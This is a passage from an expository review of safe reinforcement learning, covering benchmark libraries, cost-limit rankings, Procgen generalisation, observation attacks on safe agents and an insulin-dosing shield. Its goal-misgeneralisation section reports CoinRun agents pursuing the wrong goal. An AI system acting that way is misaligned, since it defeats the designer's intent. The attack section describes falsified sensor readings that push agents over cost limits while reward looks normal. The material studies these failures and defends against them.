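SafePO contains 16 algorithms, each in a single file. Its developers checked them line by line against well-known earlier code where it existed. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* lists SafePO and OmniSafe, which Ji also led, among the most widely adopted libraries.

Results still differ between studies that use shared code. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) used OmniSafe's versions of the algorithms it compared against and set the limit at 25. FOCOPS and PCPO earned high returns on the ant and HalfCheetah velocity tasks but had difficulty finding a policy within the limit. In the SafePO results, both algorithms stayed well within the same limit on the same robots. The studies may differ in settings and training time as well as code, so an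 algorithm's rank in a table partly reflects its implementation and settings.

Hazra and colleagues' own method, IP3O, gives the agent a small bonus for staying well below the cost limit and smoothly turns that bonus into a penalty as cost rises. It had the fewest violations overall on the velocity tasks and the Bullet Safety Gym suite. On Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, the team used a weaker bonus, and the policy often broke the limit but earned much more reward. The results depend heavily on the strength of the bonus, which the team chose separately for each suite.

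DSRL is a collection of recorded episodes for *offline* safe learning. An offline learner causes no violations during training, but its cost estimates go untested until the finished policy runs. For example, it has to estimate the cost of squeezing between two hazards if no recorded robot did so. An obvious baseline is to copy only the recorded episodes that met the cost limit. A more elaborate algorithm is worth using if it earns a higher return than this baseline without a higher cost.

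### How the ranking depends on the definition

The standard test checks whether the average cost is within the limit. Chemingui and colleagues also measured what share of individual episodes stayed within the limit over the last fifth of training, and the average return on those episodes. They trained every algorithm for ten million steps with a cost limit of 25. EVO models the rare high costs directly. Saute and Simmer both let the agent track how much of its cost allowance remains, and Simmer also varies the allowance during training. The last column below is the product of the other two, which is roughly the average return if every episode over the limit counts as zero.

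| Algorithm on PointGoal1 | Episodes within the limit | Return on those episodes | Return if the rest count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 26% | 19.2 | 5.0 |
| Saute | 56% | 14.3 | 8.0 |
| Simmer | 86% | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| SteinGate | 99% | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| EVO | 99% | 3.7 | 3.6 |

CPO has the highest return but the smallest share of safe episodes. SteinGate, which Chemingui and colleagues designed, ties with EVO for the largest share and has a much higher return than EVO. Simmer scores slightly higher than SteinGate if unsafe episodes count as zero, but 14 per cent of its episodes are unsafe, which rules it out where an unsafe episode would be a disaster. On CarGoal1, SteinGate leads even when unsafe episodes count as zero, with 12.6 against Simmer's 10.9.

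The choice of algorithm matters less on easier tasks. On CarCircle1, every algorithm except CPO kept at least 97 per cent of episodes within the limit, and their returns were all between 14 and 17.

Wagner and colleagues used a stricter test. They set the limit at zero for every algorithm that needs one, used the versions of the navigation tasks with the most hazards, and trained for 20 million steps. They reported the share of episodes with no violation and a *safe return*, in which any episode with a violation counts as zero. These are the results for seven of their eleven algorithms on the harder version of PointGoal. CUP and FOCOPS are relatives of CPO that adjust the policy in two stages, and C-TRPO is a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region.

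| Algorithm | Average return | Average cost | Episodes with no violation | Safe return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% | 0.95 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 2.2 |
| PPO with multiplier | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.1 | 17 | 79% | 0.1 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% | −2.2 |

Ranking the methods by safety gives the exact reverse of ranking them by return. CPO and C-TRPO were the safest but had negative returns, so they did not make useful progress towards the goals. SB-TRPO, which Wagner and colleagues propose, was the only one of the seven methods to keep most episodes free of violations and still earn a substantial return.

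FOCOPS has a higher safe return than SB-TRPO (2.2 against 1.6), although the runs vary enough that the order could be due to chance. Wagner and colleagues do not count FOCOPS as the winner because they compare safe returns only among algorithms with at least half their episodes free of violations. The rule is sensible, but the threshold is a choice, and a lower one would have put FOCOPS first.

In the same table, SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would be well within the usual limit of 25, even though about a third of its episodes included a violation. Those episodes must have had an average cost of about 56.

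Speed limits are much closer to being solved. On the hopper velocity task, SB-TRPO, CPO and FOCOPS completed almost every episode without a violation, with returns between 860 and 970. None of the eleven algorithms came close to that on the goal and push tasks. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the causes are common to all of them, such as violations being too rare to learn much from. They recommend adding a run-time safeguard even to their own method.

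Training length can also determine whether an algorithm passes. Milosevic and colleagues first check which methods meet the cost limit on a task, then compare returns among those that do. On PointGoal, where the limit was 25, neither of their two methods met it after one million steps. After three million, one passed with a return of 18.1 and a cost of 23.3. The cost had a spread of 11.4, though, so the average could easily have been above 25.

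### What the suites leave out

The default limit of 25 is not derived from any property of the hazards. Sharing a limit makes papers easier to compare. But OpenAI argued for constraints because people should choose the outcome they want, and researchers who use the default have not chosen an outcome for any particular robot.

Whether an algorithm passes a safety test can depend on the cost limit. Chemingui and colleagues tested SteinGate on PointGoal1 with three limits. Its cost settled below limits of 25 and 40, but with a limit of 10 it stayed close to the limit and sometimes exceeded it. Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from zero to 15 for the rival algorithms. On the easier tasks, these algorithms became much less safe and earned hardly any more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned a little more reward but became clearly less safe.

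In Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, the simulator reports every violation as it happens through a cost signal. Researchers can therefore test whether an algorithm can respect a known constraint without also testing whether it can work out what the constraint is. On a real robot, somebody has to build a detector for violations, and the agent has no reason to avoid a harm that the detector misses. *AI Safety Gridworlds* tested for that problem by hiding the performance function from the agent. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Safety-Gymnasium does not cover every kind of constraint, particularly those that matter when people and machines work together.

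**Violations during training.** Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released Safety Gym to measure progress towards agents that respect constraints *while* they train, and offered a standard way to compare agents' mistakes during learning. Many later studies mainly score the policy at or near the end of training. That is reasonable if all training takes place in simulation, as Wagner and colleagues assume, but it leaves out the case Ray and colleagues had in mind, where agents must respect constraints as they learn.

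Oh and colleagues counted violations during training on fixed-layout versions of the goal and circle tasks. CPO had the most violations on the goal task, and SAC without a safety filter had the most on the circle task. The agents with a safety filter ended up with at least as much reward as the others.

The better of their two filters allowed no violations while the robot was learning its task. The researchers first had to train the filter in the simulator, however, and the count excludes any crashes from that stage. An engineer who had to train everything on a physical robot could not expect zero violations with this method.

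**Changed conditions.** The standard tasks use the same layout generator, physics and accurate lidar in testing as in training. Holding these fixed makes it easier to tell whether an algorithm failed because of the constraint or something else, which was also an argument for using grids. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to complex real applications, and they name transfer to physical robots as promising future work. *AI Safety Gridworlds* did include one test under changed conditions, in which the agent learns to cross a bridge over lava and is then tested with the bridge moved by one cell.

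## Simulated tests of generalisation

Moving a bridge by one cell tests whether an agent has learned to cross bridges or only to follow one route. For years most benchmarks lacked this kind of test, and Atari agents kept encountering nearly identical states. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) asked in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* whether such agents were learning a skill or roughly memorising particular paths through each game.

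If every episode of a game starts in the same place and each action always has the same result, an agent can win by repeating a memorised sequence of actions, without looking at the screen. Researchers tried to prevent this by varying the start or by making some of the agent's actions repeat at random. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) cites maze experiments by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues in which such measures often failed to stop memorisation.

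The 2019 paper reproduced the problem deliberately. In each game, every episode began on the same level and continued through the others in a fixed order until the agent failed. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. Their training scores showed steady progress, but when the researchers then put levels in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

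### CoinRun and Procgen

The 2018 paper introduced CoinRun to measure this failure. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle or a monster. The coin is the only source of reward. A program builds each level from a number called a seed. It first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number and size of the level's sections and how many obstacles they contain. There are about four billion seeds, so training and test levels almost never coincide.

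Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, with the same number of training steps each time. The table shows the percentage of training levels and then of new levels that the agents completed.

| Training levels | Basic network | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 |
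| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks completed nearly all of those levels but failed a third of the new ones. The deeper network did better than the basic one only when it was trained on more levels. With 4,000 levels, its generalisation gap was 1.8 points, about the same as the basic network's gap with 16,000, but it completed 95.9 per cent of new levels, compared with 87.6 per cent for the basic network. A few thousand levels is far fewer than the simple statistical bound would require.

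The number of training levels needed to close the gap depends heavily on the game. In a second game, where the agent searched random mazes and saw only the area around it, training on 16,000 mazes still left a gap of 12 points, and the gap closed only at about 128,000.

Procgen extended the method to 16 games, including CoinRun. The games share the same 15 actions and show the agent a small colour image. The easy version, which is the usual test, has 200 training levels and allows 25 million training steps, while the hard version has 500 levels and 200 million steps. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to small training sets and needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. In some games the gap was small only because agents did badly on both.

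In many games, adding levels beyond a certain number also raised the score on the *training* levels, which is unusual in machine learning. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum, so skills learned on one level help with others. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, later used generated levels of Super Mario Bros., holding back 1,000 for testing, and again found that more training levels generally improved performance on new ones.

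### What recent scores measure

Recent Procgen results are hard to rank because the studies use different test protocols. *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (Jesson and Jiang, 2024) reports a strong result on all 16 games under the 200-level protocol. Jesson and Jiang built on VSOP, an algorithm designed to explore. They gave the agent the last 16 images instead of one and used a wider network that processes time as well as space. These changes raised the average score on new levels from 0.42 to 0.64, where 1 is roughly the best possible score. A similar change to PPO did not bring the same gain and hurt performance in some games. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO collects too little new information for a larger network to use.

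*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) tested a method that penalises complicated policies. In tests on four games with 500 hard levels, the method led to higher final performance on new levels in three games and faster learning in the fourth.

Two prominent results did not test generalisation from a limited set of levels. Both come from *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), which presented the third version of Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside it. With 50 million steps per game, Dreamer outperformed two specialised algorithms, PPG and Rainbow, but it trained on an unlimited supply of levels. Although memorising levels is little use in that setting, the score reflects both generalisation and speed of learning. The CoinRun paper had warned that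 well-chosen settings may speed up training on unlimited levels without helping an agent to generalise from a limited set. Dreamer also learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, where every episode takes place in a newly generated world. All its training runs succeeded within 100 million steps, without human demonstrations.

In *disco rl*, Oh and colleagues (2025) automatically discovered a learning rule by training many agents on Atari games, then applied the rule to Procgen. They describe this test as zero-shot because Procgen was not used to discover the rule. The agents that used the rule still trained on Procgen, so the result is about how well a learning algorithm generalises, not a policy.

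Even a score on new levels can mislead if it is not compared with random play. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested a policy that pressed buttons at random on eight of the games. In Heist, random play completed about 32 per cent of new levels and the trained agents 29 per cent, a difference too small to be meaningful. In a longer training run with a larger batch of experience, agents learned their training levels, scoring 6.94 against 3.54 for random play. On new levels they scored 3.00 against 3.15 for random play, so the training had no measurable benefit there.

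The same trained policy can also score very differently depending on how the tester picks its actions. In Miner, agents that drew actions according to the policy's probabilities scored 5.93 on new levels. When Keshari had the same agents always take their most probable action, they scored 0.60, below the 1.17 of random play. A likely reason is that an agent that always picks the same action in the same situation repeats a failing move indefinitely, as the theory of hidden uncertainty would predict, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. In Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action worked better. Most of these agents trained for only 8 million steps and were weaker than usual, so the scores are more useful for deciding how to measure agents than for judging what Procgen agents can achieve.

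### Choosing the training levels

*Environment design* selects levels from which the agent can still learn. Random generation wastes training time on levels that the agent has mastered or that are impossible to complete.

PAIRED (Dennis et al., 2020) trains three networks: a builder, an agent and a rival. The builder creates a level, and the agent and rival both play it. The builder's reward is the rival's return minus the agent's, which estimates the agent's *regret*, or how far its return fell short of the best possible.

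| Maze | Agent's return | Rival's return | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Goal around a corner | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A purely hostile builder would wall in the goal, much as the adversary in the motorway test blocked the lane. PAIRED's builder gets the most reward from the corner. The agent trains there until it also scores 9, after which the builder gets no reward from corners and has to find another weakness. However, the regret estimate depends on the rival. If neither player can yet complete a difficult but possible maze, the estimated regret is zero and the builder gets no reward for proposing it.

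*Prioritised level replay*, by Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), trains an agent on random levels, without a builder or a rival. The agent's value network predicts the return on each level. A large error suggests that the agent has something left to learn, so the algorithm ranks the levels by error and replays those with larger errors more often. In one version, a level's weight is 1 divided by its rank. If three levels have errors of 2, 0.5 and 0.1, their weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and the algorithm replays them 55, 27 and 18 per cent of the time. It also favours levels that the agent has not played recently, because their errors may be out of date. The method can replay a level too often if the outcome depends on luck, since the error stays large however long the agent practises.

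A newer method, SFL, selects levels that the agent completes about half the time. A suitable score for a level is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of completing it. The score is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and zero for levels the agent always or never completes. According to Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, SFL performs best on Kinetix, a generated world of two-dimensional physics puzzles.

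Even with SFL, agents in the standard Kinetix set-up stopped improving before ten billion steps and then got worse. Beukman and colleagues traced this to the way PPO learns. It repeatedly runs many copies of the environment at once and updates the policy from that sample each time. If the sample is small and the update large, the policy moves around a good solution without converging on it. When they increased the number of copies from about two thousand to more than a million, performance kept improving up to a trillion steps. Examining more candidate levels did not prevent the stagnation unless the agent also trained on more copies. The test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the experiment shows that an agent can keep improving on a very wide range of tasks, but does not show that it can handle tasks outside that range.

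### Learning what levels have in common

Another approach, which Xu and colleagues call system learning, keeps the levels unchanged and tries to make the policy rely on features that mean the same thing in every level. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) showed how ordinary training works against this. Two levels may begin with the same ledge, where the right action is to jump. If the first takes 10 steps to finish and the second takes 100, a final reward of 10 with γ = 0.99 is worth 9.0 at the start of the first level and 3.7 at the start of the second. To predict these values, a value network has to distinguish the two levels, perhaps by background colour. A policy that shares the value network's features also picks up these cues, which are useless in a new level.

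Their algorithm, DAAC, therefore uses separate networks for the two jobs. The policy network also learns to predict each action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average action, which depends less on the length of the level. An extension, IDAAC, adds a third network that predicts which of two images from one episode came first. The policy network learns features that make this prediction fail, which removes information about how much of the level remains.

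Methods that remove information risk removing something the agent needs. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) argues that many of these methods transfer unreliably to new tasks. It proposes a policy that processes relations between parts of the scene and learns to ignore the unnecessary ones. This significantly improved generalisation on Procgen tasks.

*Data augmentation* serves the same goal by altering the images. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues covered random rectangles of each image with random colours, so that an agent could not rely, for example, on a certain brick in a corner as its cue to jump. With 500 training levels, this noticeably improved performance on new ones. Several standard regularisation methods also helped, but combining three techniques worked only slightly better than using the best one alone, which suggests that they address much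 the same problem. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these techniques.

*Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (2020) blends images from different levels instead. If an image with a value of 8 makes up 70 per cent of the blend and one with a value of 2 makes up 30 per cent, the network learns to value the blend at 6.2. This discourages sudden changes in value between levels.

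Augmentation works only if the designer knows which changes leave the right action unchanged. Recolouring a wall is usually safe, but recolouring keys is not if each key opens the door of the same colour. Mirroring the image would teach the agent to run the wrong way unless the actions were mirrored too.

### Identifying the level during play

When two levels look alike but require different actions, the agent has to find out which one it is in. It can learn to do this through *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn. In RL², a 2016 algorithm, Duan and colleagues gave the agent a network with memory and fed it the previous action and reward along with each observation.

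Suppose half of all levels reverse the controls, and one press in ten slips and moves the character the wrong way. Training then proceeds as follows.

1. The simulator picks normal or reversed controls and clears the agent's memory.
2. The agent presses "right" and the character moves left. The probability that the controls are reversed rises from 50 to 90 per cent. A second such move would raise it to 98.8 per cent.
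3. The agent plays several episodes with the same controls and keeps its memory throughout.
4. The algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward over all these episodes, then starts again with a new draw.

The network learns to track the probabilities in its memory, without anyone programming them in, because an agent that tracks them earns more reward. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed and only the contents of its memory change. An agent that needs several episodes to adapt would break Kirk and colleagues' zero-shot rule.

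Newer *in-context* methods replace the memory with a record of past play, which the network reads as part of its input. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) moved from small grids to three Procgen games, where the images and dynamics are much harder to interpret. However, memory does not guarantee generalisation. The agents that overfitted to 16,000 random mazes had a memory, and Cobbe and colleagues questioned whether its design suited the task.

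### Learning from recorded play

These agents could all try actions during training, whereas offline agents learn only from recordings. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds on Procgen and on a simulated shopping website. The offline agents did worse in new environments. When the recordings came from many levels, simple imitation of the recorded actions also generalised better than specialised offline algorithms. Those algorithms try to improve on the recorded behaviour, which requires accurate estimates of the value of actions, and such estimates may not carry over to a new level.

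Recording more levels improved performance on new ones, whereas simply adding more data did not. This agrees with CoinRun, where agents trained for the same number of steps generalised better when those steps covered more levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) studies the same problem using a mix of recordings of expert, average and random play. It focuses on games such as Maze and Ninja, where rewards are rare and earlier offline methods had done poorly.

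### Changing one thing at a time

A new Procgen level differs from the old ones in layout, appearance and object positions all at once, so a low score could be due to any of these changes. HackAtari makes single changes to familiar Atari games. In Pong, for example, the computer's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can learn to predict the ball by watching the paddle. One variation removes this cue, without making the game harder, by having the opponent stand still after hitting the ball.

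Most robustness tests make the task harder, and people also do worse on harder tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Are Not Even Close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) instead used HackAtari to make games simpler. Scores fell sharply for agents built with several algorithms and network designs, but not for human players. Greater difficulty could not explain the drop, so the researchers concluded that the agents had relied on shortcuts. Ordinary Atari training gives an agent no reason to avoid a shortcut that always works, so the result does not show that the same networks would fail after more varied training.

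RL-ViGen separates several kinds of visual change: object appearance, lighting, camera position, scene structure and the robot's body. Wibowo and colleagues report that no method tested on it was best across all tasks and categories. One would expect this if each method protects against particular changes. Training on altered colours, for instance, teaches an agent to ignore colour but gives it no practice with a camera that has moved.

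### The moved coin

An agent can also keep its skill in a new environment but use it to pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun. They trained agents with the coin always in its usual place, next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, and then moved it. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

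In training, getting the coin and reaching the far end earned the same reward, so the agent had no evidence about which one the designer meant. More levels of the same kind do not help. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on possible solutions, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels still had the problem. Methods that look for features common to all levels may not help either, because the wall and the coin were both in every level.

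The ordinary CoinRun test cannot detect the failure because its new levels also have the coin at the far end. The agents that completed 98 per cent of them could have been pursuing either the coin or the far end. Moving the coin lowers the score, but the score alone does not show what went wrong. The following invented results are for two agents on 100 levels with the coin moved.

| Agent | Dies | Reaches the end without the coin | Collects the coin |
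|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy, right goal | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Skilled, wrong goal | 5 | 55 | 40 |

With a reward of 10 per coin, both agents have an average return of 4. The clumsy agent needs more training, but more training on the original levels would only make the skilled one better at running past coins. A tester therefore has to record where each agent went as well as its return.

Sometimes the intended goal is itself ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It preferred the gem. This was a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training mazes did not distinguish between the two.

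The most reliable remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in some levels and found that the agent missed it less often as the share of those levels grew. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and then placed coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level. This agent could find coins anywhere in a level, so the training positions did not have to cover all the test positions. But the designer had to notice beforehand that the coin and the wall always appeared together. A complex environment may have many such pairs, and a designer is unlikely to identify them all.

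Other remedies are meant to work without that foresight. ACE, the algorithm in *CoinRun*, keeps learning without rewards in levels where the coin has moved, and the paper reports that it pursued the coin. The agent can learn from these levels that the coin and the wall are separate things, but not which of them earned the reward, so it also needs some assumption about which to prefer. It also needs access to the changed levels before it can adapt, so it would not pass a zero-shot test.

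In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent request help from a supervisor in unfamiliar situations. Help improved the agent's performance, but methods that used its internal state to decide when to request help tended to do so only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin. If so, an agent that had never needed to detect the coin would have no internal sign that the coin had moved.

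## Experiments that test safety under attack and under changed conditions

The agent that ran past the moved coin lost only points. Failure can be more serious for an agent with a cost limit, and training shows only that the agent meets the limit under training conditions. The standard safety suites keep the same physics and sensors in testing, so they cannot show whether the agent would still meet the limit if these changed. Researchers have tested this by falsifying an agent's sensor readings, giving it a new patient to treat, or altering the machinery it controls.

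### Attacks that raise cost

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, attacked agents that had learned to stay within a cost limit. As in earlier attacks on observations, the adversary could slightly change each observation but not the true state.

Attacks designed for ordinary agents worked poorly here. One attack picks the reading that changes the agent's action most. It reduced the reward but often failed to increase safety violations, because an agent that makes little progress stays away from danger. On one task, random noise was more dangerous than this attack.

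Liu and colleagues therefore built two new adversaries. One picks the false reading that leads the agent to the action with the highest expected future cost, and the other picks the one that leads to the highest expected future reward. Raising the reward is also an attack on safety, because the best permitted policy already earns as much as the cost limit allows, so anything that makes it earn more must push it over the limit. The delivery van with a cost limit of 25 earned 8 per trip by driving fast on half its trips. If false readings make it drive fast on three trips in four, its average cost rises to 32.5, but it also earns 9 per trip, so an operator who watches only the reward would see an improvement.

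The argument applies only to the best permitted policy. A mediocre policy could earn more reward and stay within the limit, so an experiment was needed to test whether the threat applies to trained agents.

The team used a simulated car, drone and four-legged ant. In the Run task, an agent earns reward for speed but incurs cost if it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle wider than the region it is allowed to enter. The standard agents used PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier. Each cell in the table below gives the average reward, then the cost.

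| Task | Standard, no attack | Standard, reward-raising attack | Defended, no attack | Defended, reward-raising attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 498 / 0 | 552 / 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0 | 359 / 79 | 226 / 0 | 242 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 714 / 121 | 596 / 0 | 679 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 296 / 89 | 275 / 0 | 281 / 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 122 / 20 | 358 / 0.5 | 364 / 2.4 |
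| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 232 / 81 | 123 / 0.5 | 129 / 3.0 |

The reward-raising attack greatly increased the standard agents' cost on every task. On most tasks the resulting cost was at least as high as under the cost-raising attack, and on Ant-Run it was nearly twice as high.

The reward-raising attack was less reliably hidden than the theory suggests. Reward rose on four tasks but fell by a third on Car-Circle and by 83 per cent on Drone-Circle, which any operator would notice. One likely reason is that the adversary estimates future reward as if the agent's observations will be accurate from the next step on, when every later observation is also false. The cost-raising attack could also be hard to notice, since it left reward within 2 per cent of normal on three tasks.

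The defence is to train the agent while the adversary falsifies its readings, so that the multiplier responds to the cost the agent incurs under attack. The permitted error starts small and grows, which keeps the agent from becoming too cautious early on. The defended agents in the table trained against the reward-raising adversary. They kept their cost below 7 on every task, but earned 11 to 49 per cent less reward than standard agents did without an attack.

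Defences that needed less computation failed. Training with random noise left the car's cost at 184 under attack. The smoothness penalty, which had protected the simulated humanoid's return well, left the ant's cost on the Run task at 123, no better than with no defence. It preserved the ant's reward, so it would have passed a test that recorded only reward.

Training against one attack partly protected agents against the other. Agents trained against the cost-raising attack had costs of up to 13.5 under the reward-raising one. In the reverse test, the highest cost was 6.8.

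The low costs in these experiments do not guarantee that an agent would meet its limit against every adversary with the same permitted error. Meeting it against the worst possible cost-raising adversary would guarantee this, but the adversaries tested only approximate the worst one. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the total cost can exceed the limit. The bound depends on how sharply the policy responds to small changes in its input, and it is very loose. Suppose that γ is 0.99, that no step costs more than 1, and that a false reading shifts at most one percentage point of probability between actions. The bound then allows a total cost about 980 above the limit, although the total can never be more than 100.

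### New patients

An agent's surroundings can change without an attack. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents that keep one diabetic patient safe can do the same for others. Their simulator includes ten simulated children, ten adolescents and ten adults, and models three conditions: type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one.

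Every five minutes, the agent can recommend a dose of insulin, some carbohydrate, both or neither. It observes a noisy glucose reading, the insulin still active in the body, and the timing of meals. It does not observe how strongly the patient responds to insulin, so the patient is a hidden context in a contextual MDP. The cost rises as glucose leaves the safe range, and rises more steeply when glucose is too low, which is the more acute danger.

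Kwon and colleagues trained eight safe algorithms on one patient in each age group and condition, for five million steps. They then froze the policies and tested them for seven simulated days on the nine other patients in the group. The main measure was *time in range*, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The last three columns show how many percentage points a run-time shield, described below, added for the new patients. CRPO alternates between raising reward and reducing cost, and RCPO subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward.

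| Algorithm | Training patient | New patients | Shield's gain, type 1 | Shield's gain, type 2 with pump | Shield's gain, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO with multiplier | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
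| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Seven algorithms kept their training patient in range more than 80 per cent of the time, but none did so with new patients. Their time in range fell by between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points, or two to three hours a day, and a separate index of clinical risk also got worse for all seven. PCPO scored slightly higher on new patients than on its training patient, but only because it had never learned to treat the training patient.

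These clinical measures show that care got worse. They do not include the cost that the agents learned to limit, so they do not show how far the agents exceeded their formal limit.

### How much does training on one patient explain?

The size of the gap is less surprising given that each policy trained on a single patient. CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels still failed a third of new ones. Kwon and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that data about individual patients are scarce. They also argue that training on one patient stops the agent from memorising many patients' characteristics and forces it to learn general dynamics. Results from CoinRun and Procgen suggest the opposite, since agents in those games relied less on memorisation as the number of training levels grew.

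The experiment does not include agents trained on several patients, so it cannot show whether the gap comes from the safe algorithms or from having too few training patients. A better test would train agents on one, three and nine patients for the same total number of steps, then test them on patients that none of them had trained on. If the gap nearly closed with nine, the remedy would be more varied training. The experiment also has no ordinary agent that maximises reward without a safety limit, so it does not show that safety generalises worse than reward.

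Some of the new patients may be harder to treat. Training a policy directly on each of them would show how much time in range was achievable. For type 2 diabetes with a pump, the shield raised CPO to 95 per cent on the new patients, so most of the shortfall in that group was avoidable. Episode length probably does not explain the shortfall, because Kwon and colleagues also scored the training patient over seven days, although the training episodes had lasted one day.

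### A shield that predicts glucose

The shield leaves the policy unchanged and checks its recommendations with a separate predictor. The predictor combines several basic learned patterns of glucose change, using weights fitted to the patient's recent readings, so it can adjust to a new patient without retraining.

- Below 60 mg/dL, the shield prescribes a rescue snack and opposes any insulin.
- From 60 to 80, it leaves the decision to the policy, because predictions in this zone made it overreact to noise.
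- At 80 or above, it takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, pairs them with every possible meal size, and predicts glucose for each pair. It penalises any pair whose predicted glucose falls below 80 or comes too close to the upper limit of 180.

The penalties make an action much less likely but do not forbid it. The mildest one reduces its odds about 150-fold.

Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds if the predictor is accurate enough. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − α, the predictor never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL over the period it covers. An action passes the check only if predicted glucose stays at 80 mg/dL or above, so true glucose then stays at 70 mg/dL or above with probability at least 1 − α.

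It is unclear whether the predictor is that accurate. In the main test, its typical error two hours ahead was about 4.4 mg/dL, less than half the margin of 10, but its largest errors could still exceed that margin. In another test in the same study, the average error was about 13 for adults with type 1 diabetes and 30 for children. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. If α were 5 per cent and each two-hour period were independent, a patient would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one failure a day.

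The largest gain was 14 points, for PPO with a multiplier in type 2 diabetes with a pump. Most gains were much smaller. The improvement is fairly consistent across algorithms, but its size is uncertain because the study's figures conflict. In a later table, CPO's average gain over the three conditions is 3.5 points, which is lower than its gain in any one of them.

The shield barely helped PCPO because it chooses among actions to which the policy already gives high probability, and few of PCPO's were good. It slightly reduced CUP's time in range in type 1 diabetes. For patients without a pump, it made glucose more variable under three algorithms, probably because rescue snacks cause sudden rises. An unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the shield's predictions.

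Prediction did matter, however, when Kwon and colleagues compared this shield with one that used fixed thresholds, much like the automatic cut-off in some insulin pumps. For PPO with a multiplier in type 1 diabetes, the fixed rules reduced low-glucose events from 13.3 to 3.5 per cent but raised high-glucose events from 2.0 to 14.2 per cent. Time in range fell by more than five percentage points.

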